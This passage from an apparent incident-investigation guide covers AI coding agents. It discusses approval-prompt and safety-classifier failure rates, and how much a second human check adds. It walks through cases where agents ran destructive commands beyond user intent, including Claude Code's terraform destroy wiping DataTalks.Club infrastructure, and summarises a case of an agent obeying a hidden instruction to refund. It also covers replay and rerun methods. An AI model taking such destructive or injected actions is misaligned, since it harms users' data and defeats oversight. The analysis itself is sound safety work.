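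Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

This is much better evidence than the 97% figure, but Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default. Testers with no code of their own at risk may also have been less careful than developers working on a live system. The result is a reason not to assume that people will catch even an obvious danger, though the rate at which they do could be quite different at a particular company.

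Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own modes and tasks, so approval may not explain all of this difference.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

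#### Studies of users

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Their approval decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or sensitive data. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also want tools to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

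These are mostly self-reports, and people may be less careful late in a long session than they say they are. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on a model to review them, and others wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

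*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which appears to be the paper on this experiment, reports that the simulated agent started the excessive actions itself. The prompts described each action without recommending approval, so a nudge from the prompt is unlikely to explain the result.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of problems that had already occurred. User review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. These counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both. Incident reports can't be used to estimate a rate, but these show that missing and uninformative prompts are both common enough to investigate.

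### When two checks fail together

Companies often respond to a bad approval by adding a second approver. This helps less if the second approver tends to miss the same things as the first. Human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people make errors, has a standard way to calculate how much the second approver helps.

The method comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. It grew out of work at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s, and engineers first used it on nuclear weapons. An analyst starts with k, the probability that the second check would fail if nothing connected it to the first. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence and calculates the probability that the second check fails given that the first has failed. This table works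 through two checks that each miss 5% of harmful requests:

| Dependence | Second check misses, given that the first did | With k = 5% | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

Two independent checks would let through one harmful request in 400. With high dependence between the checks, about one in 38 would get through, so the second approver would stop only about half of what the first one missed.

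#### Choosing a level

Swain and Guttmann advise a higher level of dependence when two tasks are close together in time or space, are parts of the same function, or are done by people with similar training and status. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should use the higher one.

They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone rechecks a column of figures by adding it in the same direction, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding it in the other direction lowers the dependence. If the person waits a day and starts again without looking at the earlier work, the arithmetic may be nearly independent. But the same person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way both times.

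A second approver who sees the same prompt a minute later is like the person who adds the column in the same direction. If the prompt leaves out the email address, dependence is complete for that error unless one of the approvers looks elsewhere. A second approver who checks the recipients in the mail system is much more likely to notice the mistake. For a similar reason, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier, since they could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

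#### How reliable the equations are

The equations make an analyst's assumption explicit, but they don't show that it is correct. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the fixed degrees of dependence (5%, about 14% and 50% for the three middle levels) never had a documented technical basis. According to the handbook itself, later researchers were expected to revise them.

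They propose estimating the degree of dependence, a, from experiments:

a = 100(m − wk)/(w(1 − k))

Here w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m is the number in which both actions failed. For eight pairs of actions by students on a reactor simulator, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate relied on only one or two joint failures, and the researchers took k from another method, so these results are very preliminary.

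Anthropic's test has enough cases to try the same calculation. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers blocked 6 of them, so testers missed 95% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 86% of all dangerous commands. This gives a value of about 62% for *a*, slightly above the handbook's "high" level. With only 6 blocked commands, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 86%.

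The classifier and the testers judged the commands separately, but some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. For a company that already uses auto mode, a second check by people like these testers would have blocked just 6 more commands out of 1,053.

When there are more than two tasks, the handbook's model assumes that each depends only on the one immediately before it. This fits approval prompts poorly, because the testers became less careful over a whole session. Swain and Guttmann recommend using real data instead of their equations where it exists, and a company can collect this data by testing its own approvers. The NRC has also developed a newer model based on how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

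### The loss of DataTalks.Club's infrastructure

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a website for a second project. That night the agent deleted the whole system behind the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list. The command can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on which state file is in the folder.

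The chart below combines Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* with his later interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* All the events before the loss happened that evening, except those on the secondary line, which Grigorev doesn't date.

| Line | Event | Conditions that bore on it |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary | Grigorev told the agent to reuse the course platform's Terraform project | Agent had advised a separate project; sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month |
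| Secondary | Grigorev started the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts | |
| Primary | Agent began creating resources | State file was still on Grigorev's old computer |
| Primary | Grigorev stopped the agent | Plan listed about a hundred resources instead of five or six |
| Primary | Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new resources | |
| Primary | Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer | Folder contained the production state file |
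| Primary | Agent unpacked the folder over the current state file | Grigorev did not notice |
| Primary | Agent proposed `terraform destroy` | Agent had been deleting resources individually |
| Primary | Grigorev let the agent continue | Grigorev believed that the state file listed only the new resources |
| Primary | Agent ran `terraform destroy` | Production state file was in the folder |
| Primary | AWS deleted the production infrastructure (loss event) | One state file covered development and production; database had no deletion protection |

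Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, also deleted the database's automatic backups. Its support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Claude Code showed no approval prompt before the deletion because Grigorev had turned prompts off. Terraform normally requires confirmation before it destroys anything, but Grigorev calls the command "auto-approve" in his timeline, which suggests that this confirmation was also off.

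The agent announced what it was about to do, and Grigorev saw the message, but his two accounts differ slightly. In the first, he said the agent stated that it would run the command and he didn't stop it. In the interview, he said the agent asked whether it should, and he thought it made sense. The run's log would show whether the agent waited for an answer. If it didn't wait, it would be wrong to write "Grigorev approved the command".

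A prompt that displayed only `terraform destroy` would probably have made no difference, since Grigorev already thought the command was a good idea. A list of the resources it would delete might well have stopped him. A surprisingly long list of resources had made him interrupt the agent earlier that evening, which is reasonable evidence, though he could have been too tired or confident to read a second list.

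Before the agent replaced the state file, Grigorev had also told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. He still thought of `destroy` as a quicker way to delete the new resources, so his consent did not cover the production database.

Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the sequence and passes the necessity test, but the missing deletion protection and the unnoticed change of state file also pass that test. Grigorev calls the incident his fault. He then stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, moved the state file to shared storage, and made backups that Terraform doesn't control.

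### The Kiro disruption and Amazon's reply

The second case is harder to chart because the people involved disagree about what happened. In December 2025, a disruption affected an AWS service that customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

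Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It argued that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* also reports Amazon's statements that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the permissions were broader than expected.

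The approval branch therefore remains mostly unknown:

| Item for the chart | Status |
|---|---|
| Role had broader permissions than expected | Stated by Amazon |
| Engineers allowed Kiro to make changes | Reported by the Financial Times; could mean a prompt, a standing permission or the assignment of the task |
| Kiro deleted the environment | Presumptive; reported as Kiro's decision by anonymous sources |
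| Prompt showed the deletion | No evidence either way |
| AWS service stopped working | Agreed, though the accounts describe its length differently |

The investigator should first check what "engineers allowed" means. If someone saw a prompt to delete the environment and allowed it, the investigator should look at the prompt and at what that person knew. If the engineers had only given Kiro a task and a role, nobody approved the deletion. The internal review that the newspaper mentions may show which happened, but Amazon's public reply doesn't.

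Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because a role can be too broad and an agent can then choose a destructive action that the role permits. If both are true, correcting either would probably have prevented the disruption, so both are causal factors. A person could have misused the same role, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show that a person given the same task would have chosen to delete the environment.

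One of Amazon's fixes was mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This second human check may catch a role that is too broad if the reviewer examines what the role can do, but it adds little if the reviewer approves the request because the first engineer seems competent.

### Is "the user approved it" a cause?

There is a good case for including the human approval on the chart as a causal factor. If a person could have stopped the action by clicking "refuse", the approval passes the necessity test just as the agent's call does. Leaving it off would hide a failed safeguard. It would also imply that approvers aren't responsible for what they allow, which few companies would accept. Grigorev says he doesn't blame Claude, and that he would not have made the same mistake by hand.

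The main argument against naming the approval as the cause is that this finding is nearly always available, since a refusal would have prevented almost any loss that follows an approval. It rarely helps to explain why the safeguard failed and, like "operator error", tends to lead only to advice to be more careful. In Anthropic's test, 86% of the testers allowed a clearly dangerous command. If most people would have given the same answer, replacing or retraining one of them is unlikely to prevent the next loss.

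I think an approval should go on the chart as a causal factor when a specific person answered a specific prompt and a refusal would have stopped the loss. It should never be the only causal factor, and the report should state what the person allowed. For example, "Manager approved the email" is accurate but incomplete. A better entry is "Manager allowed an email after a prompt that showed the subject and message but not the address", because it shows the company what to fix in the prompt.

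The investigator can better judge how much weight to put on the person's answer by showing the same prompt, mixed in with harmless ones, to several colleagues who don't know about the incident and counting how many refuse it. If nearly all allow it, the prompt or the number of prompts is probably the better thing to change. If most refuse, the investigator should ask what was different for the original approver, such as an urgent deadline or an earlier assurance from the agent. If nobody saw a prompt during the incident, the investigator should instead look at who set the permissions and what they expected the agent to do with them.

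## Replaying a run, and where the branches stop holding

An investigator can go back over a failed run in two ways. Playback steps through the recorded outputs without calling the model again. A rerun restores the state at some step and lets the model decide again from there, so the outcome may differ from the recorded one.

In the refund case, playback of step 3 will show the agent writing $640 every time. In ten reruns from that step, the agent might write $640 seven times and $80 three times. The three correct runs mean that the agent could have written $80 with the same information, not that the log is wrong.

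### What playback can test

*Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that turns agents' failures into repeatable tests. The tool replayed six recorded failures 20 times each without calling a model, and every repetition was identical. We should expect identical replays when nothing random is left, and they let anyone check an investigator's account of a run.

Playback can also test a repair. *Chronicle* can run new code at chosen points and take everything else from the record. Suppose the shop switches the payment service's comparison back on. The investigator can then send the service the recorded $640 request and see whether it refuses. The replay works only up to the refusal, because the log doesn't contain what the agent would have done next.

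There are several arrangements between pure playback and a fully live rerun:

| Arrangement | Model's decisions | Tool results | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Recorded | Recorded | What the agent read, wrote and did |
| Playback with repaired code | Recorded | New from the repaired part, recorded elsewhere | Whether the repair would have stopped the recorded call |
| Rerun with frozen tools | New | Recorded or simulated | How much the model's choices vary |
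| Live rerun | New | New | How the whole system behaves now |

Frozen tools need some preparation. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that recorded answers aren't enough if the agent asks a different question, so the investigator needs a rule for calls that aren't in the record. The investigator also needs to reset any simulated database between attempts.

Mode names can be misleading. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, the "exact" mode reports whether the recording has a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call, but doesn't run anything. An experimental mode lets the user substitute a different tool result, but this changes only the saved output and never reaches the agent. An investigator who didn't know this could conclude that the tool result had made no difference.

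### Why a rerun takes a different path

| Source of variation | What changes | What to save or hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws each fragment of the model's text at random | Temperature, other settings and any seed |
| Server batching | Other users' requests alter the arithmetic | Usually beyond the customer's control |
| Tools and network | A service gives a new answer, a late one or none | Raw results, including errors and delays |
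| Random streams outside the model | A tool or test environment draws its own random numbers | Each stream's seed and current position |
| Time | Dates move on and credentials expire | The time the agent saw |
| Compacted history | The harness writes a different summary | The original summary |
| Changed or retired model | The provider updates the model or withdraws it | Exact version and date |

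Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the answers repeatable on a shared server, even though it removes the sampling by making the software always choose the most probable token (a fragment of text).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. An agent's answer therefore depends slightly on other users' requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

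Mahale reports that a lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to differ at the 103rd. When the lab used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Besides batching, the number and version of the graphics processors change responses, especially for models that write out long reasoning, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Vosti* (2026) adds that a server's scheduler and cache can also change the answer, so fixing the arithmetic alone may not make responses repeatable.

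Providing repeatable answers has also reduced how much output a system can produce. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable answers cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) achieves the same repeatability by controlling the size and shape of each computation, and produces 15% to 324% more output than the earlier method. Providers may therefore offer repeatable answers more often in future, but an investigator shouldn't assume that a hosted model gives them.

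Repeating a run exactly is much easier on one's own machine. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observed that a local model handling one request at a time repeated its answers exactly when given a fixed seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated all 34 calls exactly on a server they controlled. In their reruns on a hosted model, the agent had already left the recorded path in 52 of 56 calls, so they could compare only four, and none matched. That is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

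### How soon runs diverge

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on each problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in a simple harness first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero, both within the first paragraph or so. Across all the combinations, the share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one set of runs to another, and temperature zero did not reliably reduce the variation.

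One pair of runs shows how a trivial difference in wording can lead to a different outcome. An agent at temperature zero tried twice to change how the web framework Django handles a list of pages. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched only the file it assumed was right, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

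But different wording doesn't always lead to different actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

| What Yagubyan compared between runs of the same task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent called, in order | 0.87 out of 1 |
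| The inputs it gave them | 0.69 out of 1 |
| Its final message | Identical in under 5% of comparisons |

When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. That share is partly to be expected, because even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average.

Runs succeeded 90% of the time on tasks where the order of tools was fairly stable and 61% of the time on tasks where it was not. Variation in the inputs had no clear connection with success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. I don't think that conclusion carries over to accidents, because in the lunch example the agent used the right tool but gave it the wrong address. The inputs also varied more when the request was ambiguous, as "the design team" was.

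### Hidden state and the replay certificate

An investigator who wants to rerun step 30 has to restore the files, databases and history as they stood at that step, and even a perfect copy may not be enough.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this without a language model. A fixed script called tools in a test environment where each call had a 5% or 20% chance of failing, and it retried any call that failed. They took a snapshot of the environment partway through, let the original run continue, then restored five copies of the snapshot and let each of those continue too. They did this for 24 states.

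The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states but differed from the original run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

All five copies differed from the original run because they restarted the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, while the original was already partway through it. A seed determines the whole sequence, but not the program's position in it. Once the researchers saved and restored the position as well as the seed, every copy matched the original.

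Comparing several restored copies with each other is therefore a bad test, because they can all be wrong in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between a restored state and a separate reference run. An investigator could produce one like this:

1. Start a test run in the same kind of environment as the incident, and save its state partway through.
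2. Let the test run continue under a fixed script, and record every call, result and change.
3. Restore the saved state and continue it under the same script.
4. Compare the two continuations, and repeat the test from other states.
5. Report how many matched, including any restorations that failed, and compare this with a pass mark set beforehand.

The type of certificate needed depends on the claim. To show that a particular path repeats exactly, the investigator needs the original and restored continuations to match call by call, with the same random numbers in both. A claim that the agent deletes data in about 10% of runs from some state requires only that the original and restored states produce similar percentages, but checking this takes many runs from each. With a hosted model, usually only the second kind of certificate is available.

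After an incident, the original run is over and can't serve as the reference. The investigator can instead repeat the recorded tool calls from the beginning in an isolated copy of the system and compare the results with the log. In the experiment with the script, a state rebuilt this way matched the original in all 24 cases.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, by running the recorded code again without a model. With the runs' declared settings, 42 passed all the checks. When the researchers reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed. Most of the difference was in the printed output. When they compared only database changes and test results, the gap shrank from 26 runs to 4.

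In one case, the same call returned the same response but changed the database differently. Comparing tool results would have missed this, so the investigator should also compare the files or rows that changed. Restoring an earlier state can also fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that AppWorld kept using databases held in memory after they copied the old files back, and it displayed no error.

Compaction is harder to test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study in which Min and colleagues rebuilt the state at 590 compactions, then let agents continue with either the new summary or a less compacted history. Min and colleagues checked that both agents started from the same recorded code, but not that the code produced the same state both times. If a model writes the summary, a rerun from before the compaction will also probably produce a different one. To find out what the agent could have done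 with the original summary, an investigator has to start the rerun after the compaction.

### Four kinds of damage to an event tree

An event tree assumes that many runs can reach the same branch point and that each branch has a probability. Randomness can undermine these assumptions in four ways.

#### Runs don't line up

Step numbers can't serve as branch points, because step 12 may be a file search in one run and a deletion in the next. Exact text is even worse, since about half of all pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs at its usual temperature had diverged by the fifth token. A tree that branched on exact wording would give almost every run its own path, and each branch's probability would be based on one run.

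Exact actions have the same problem in a milder form. If an agent has an 80% chance of repeating each of its 30 actions, given that it has repeated all the earlier ones, it will repeat the whole sequence in about one run in 800 (0.8³⁰). The investigator would learn very little from failing to see the sequence again, because almost any long sequence is rare, including successful ones.

#### The incident's path may be rare

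Suppose the investigator reruns the task 50 times and the agent never deletes anything. If the true chance of a deletion were 6% per run, a set of 50 reruns would still contain no deletions about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰), so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. At a company where 1,000 runs a year start this way, that could mean 60 deletions a year.

Starting the reruns later in the run helps when the failure is rare. In the staging example, whose figures are invented, the agent permanently destroys data 0.15 times per 1,000 runs. Fifty reruns from the credential error would have less than a 1% chance of including such a loss. But once the agent has found a production credential, it sends a destructive call 10% of the time, so 50 reruns from that point should produce about five such calls. These reruns estimate only that branch's probability, and the investigator still needs ordinary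 logs to find out how often an agent finds a production credential.

#### The figures belong to one system

*NovaFabric* treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, because hosted models change. Mahale is stricter and considers a replay valid only within one fixed combination of hardware and software.

An investigator who lowers the temperature so that reruns vary less may in effect be measuring a different agent. In Bjarnason and colleagues' simple harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2, the larger model in the same study, showed no significant change. According to Shah, some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

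Each figure on the tree should therefore be labeled with the model version, harness, settings and dates of the runs that produced it. If the provider has retired the model, the company can still play back the incident. It can also rerun the task with the replacement model to help decide whether the danger remains, but the result shouldn't go on the old model's tree.

#### Missing state hides a branch

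Suppose the payment service fails to reply in time, the refund agent tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. If the investigator's simulated service always replies at once, no number of reruns will reproduce the second payment, and the event tree will have one branch where the real system has two.

The certificate experiment had the same flaw. Its five restored copies always took the same path, so an analyst who saw only the copies might have given that path a probability of 1.

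The investigator can fix this by giving the hidden factor its own heading, such as "payment service replies in time", and taking its probability from the service's logs. The investigator should restore the random stream's exact position to reproduce the incident, but start each rerun at a different position in the stream to estimate how often the incident would happen.

### The branches that survive

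A branch holds up much better when its definition is a functional state, which is a fact about the system or the history that an investigator can check however the agent brought it about. "Production data deleted" is a functional state, and "agent called volumeDelete" is an exact action. Suppose four reruns of a task like the one at PocketOS, in a test copy of the system, go like this:

| Rerun | What the agent did after the credential error | Called volumeDelete? | Production data deleted? |
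|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted the production volume | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Deleted every table in the production database | No | Yes |
| 3 | Deleted an empty staging volume | Yes | No |
| 4 | Asked the developer for a new credential | No | No |

Both columns contain two "yes" answers, but not for the same reruns. An analyst who counts calls to volumeDelete would include the harmless third run and leave out the second, which was as destructive as the first. Counting deletions of production data instead lets the analyst put all four runs on the same tree.

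Functional states let us compare runs but not predict their outcomes. For DeepSWE-preview in the second of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, five attempts would solve 52.9% of problems at least once but only 15.5% every time. The same agent would both succeed and fail on about 37% of problems, so "problem solved" was a usable branch in that study but still needed a probability.

In the experiment with random tool failures, the copies always reached the same final result as the original run, even when their paths differed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the script retried failed calls and so usually reached the same result. An agent that responds to a failed call by trying something else could reach a quite different one. The 24 states were also not a random sample, and even if they had been, finding no differences would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

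Branches that depend on fixed rules, such as a credential's permissions, are the most reliable. An investigator can test one by sending the recorded request to a copy of the service, and the result will hold until someone changes the rule.

A functional state can also be too broad. Two runs may both have a production credential in the history, but one agent found it in a file and the other got it from a developer with a warning. To check whether the runs belong at the same branch point, the analyst can group the reruns by route and compare what happened next. If the agent sent a destructive call in 18 of 100 runs on the first route and 2 of 100 on the second (invented figures), the 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 27% and 0.2% to 7%. These don't overlap, so the tree needs a separate branch for each route. If the counts were 11 and 9, the intervals would mostly overlap and one branch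 would be enough.

The exact path of the incident still belongs on the events-and-causal-factors chart, where it needs no probability. If the logs show that the agent called volumeDelete at a certain time, that event keeps its solid outline even if no rerun repeats it. The investigator should revise the chart if playback reveals an error in the record, but not because the agent behaved differently in a rerun.

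## Rerunning a step to test whether it mattered

In the refund case, the investigator concluded from the log that the case note was most likely the decisive step, but couldn't tell whether the agent wrote $640 because the count of returned lamps was so far down the return record. To find out, the investigator can move the count to the top of the record, rerun the agent from that point many times, and see how often it still overpays.

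Patterns across past runs, like the link between rereading and failed refunds, only make a cause plausible, as the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a real example of a misleading pattern. The designers of a safety benchmark put malicious content in responses from outside services in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. Such responses carried the malicious content behind 84.9% of agents' unsafe actions, but because this share is so close to the share of tasks designed that way, it doesn't show that agents trust these responses too much.

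### The basic test

1. Define the bad outcome with a fixed rule, such as "customer received more than $80".
2. Restore the run as it stood just before the suspect step.
3. Let the agent continue many times with nothing changed. These reruns are the control.
4. Restore the same state, change one thing, and let the agent continue as many times again.
5. Compare the two rates of bad outcomes, and report an interval for the difference.

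Suppose the agent overpays in 70 of 100 control reruns and in 20 of 100 reruns with the count at the top of the record. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 37 to 61, so the position of the count clearly affected how often the agent overpaid.

The control is essential because investigators start with a run that failed. In this example, the agent would have paid the right amount in 30% of reruns without any edit. An investigator who compared the edited reruns only with the original run would credit those successes to the edit, even if it had no effect.

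Detecting a small difference takes many reruns. With n reruns on each side and a failure rate of p, the smallest difference a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). For failure rates near one half, 50 reruns on each side can detect a difference of 28 percentage points, but detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 400 on each side.

A correction can also easily change two things by accident. A case note corrected to "Refund due: $80, after checking the count" supplies the right amount but also reminds the agent to check. A third set of reruns with a harmless edit of similar length (a placebo) helps show whether the agent is reacting to the correction or to any change at all.

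### What an investigator can change

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, offers five changes at a chosen step. After each one, the agent makes all its later decisions again.

| Change | Example in the refund case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | Let the model write the case note again | Could the run have ended differently from here? |
| Force an action | Put $80 in the case note | Would the right amount have prevented the loss? |
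| Replace a tool result | Move the count to the top of the return record | Did the layout matter? |
| Edit the history | Remove an earlier message about delays | Did that message matter? |
| Swap the model | Let another model continue from step 3 | Would another model have done better? |

Resampling has the same model decide again from the same history, without any edit, so it measures how much the outcome still depends on chance at that step. It can't measure the influence of a step where the model always makes the same choice, because every rerun repeats the original action. Mahale recommends reporting how often the action changed, so that readers can recognise this case. Mahale also rejects the alternative of deleting the step, which would put the agent in a situation it would never normally meet.

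Some explanations concern the whole history, for example that the agent became careless after reading its own mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four edits for testing such explanations.

| Edit to the history | What the investigator does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects the agent's earlier errors | Earlier errors led to later ones |
| Provenance swap | Keeps a wrong statement word for word but attributes it to somebody else | The agent relied on the statement because of its source |
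| Placebo history | Substitutes harmless text of the same length | The history was too long, whatever it contained |
| Counterfactual injection | Adds an error, an outdated value or a summary to a sound history | That item is enough to produce the failure |

These edits can have large effects. In one cited study, researchers took wrong statements from a model's own reasoning and presented them as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The study used short maths and logic problems, not agents' work.

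Correcting an agent's history can create an impossible situation if the error also changed the outside world. Suppose the investigator corrects the amount in the history, but the shop's database still contains a case note for $640. If the agent rereads the note, it will find a figure that, according to its history, it never wrote. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator should start the rerun before the agent saved the note, or correct both the history and the note.

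### When a harmless step seems to matter

Resampling has a serious flaw as a way of finding the decisive step. Suppose the investigator resamples each step of the refund run 100 times, with these invented results:

| Rerun starts at | Overpayments |
|---|---|
| Step 1, reading the order | 71 |
| Step 2, reading the return record | 69 |
| Step 3, writing the case note | 70 |
| Step 4, reading the refund policy | 100 |
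| Step 5, calling the payment tool | 100 |

When the agent reruns from step 1, where it reads the order, it also writes a new case note, and about 30% of new notes have the right amount. This makes reading the order seem to matter as much as writing the note. The same is true of every step before the decisive one, because rerunning from any of them also reruns the decisive step.

Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still has an effect, meaning that the interval for the effect excludes zero. This is the point of commitment, after which the outcome is settled. In the table, that step is the case note. In Shah's own example, a support agent obeys a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the rule selects the step where the agent decided to pay, not the later payment call.

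The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent notices its mistake at the payment call in 5% of reruns. In 20 reruns, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it never notices the mistake there, and the rule would then select the case note. With 200 reruns, the rule would almost certainly select the payment call. Publishing the rate for every step tested is therefore safer than publishing only the selected step.

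### A chain worked in full

Mahale's answer is to rerun the later steps with the same random numbers that they used in the original run. The paper demonstrates this on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- The first idle step produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nothing uses the result.
- The retrieval, *a*, is also 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- The second idle step is like the first.
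- The tool call, *b*, copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

The outcome is y = 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, so it depends on the retrieval both directly and through the tool call. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1, and the tool call copies the retrieval if the number is below 0.9. In the recorded run, the retrieval was 1 and the number was 0.770, so the tool call and the outcome were both 1.

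The effect of a step is the average outcome after resampling it, minus the recorded outcome. With fresh random numbers for all later steps, the effects are:

- **First idle step.** The retrieval is redrawn too, so it averages 0.5, and so does the tool call. The outcome averages 0.5, and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
- **Retrieval.** The same steps that matter are redrawn, so the effect is again −0.5.
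- **Second idle step.** The retrieval stays at 1 and the tool call averages 0.9. The outcome averages 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the effect is −0.05.
- **Tool call.** The calculation is the same, so the effect is −0.05.

The first idle step gets exactly the same score as the retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so more reruns would not separate the two scores.

Now suppose the later steps reuse their original numbers. Resampling the first idle step has an effect of 0, because the retrieval again comes out as 1 and the tool call again copies it. Resampling the retrieval gives 0 half the time. When it does, the tool call copies the 0, because its number is still 0.770, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, so the effect is −0.5.

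| Step | Effect with fresh numbers | Effect with reused numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column comes from resampling one step while holding all later steps to their recorded actions. If the tool call stays at 1, resampling the retrieval lowers the average outcome only to 0.75. So half of the retrieval's effect is direct, and half passes through the tool call. This figure needs some caution because when the retrieval becomes 0, the chain would produce a tool call of 1 only one time in ten.

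#### Why zero doesn't prove a step harmless

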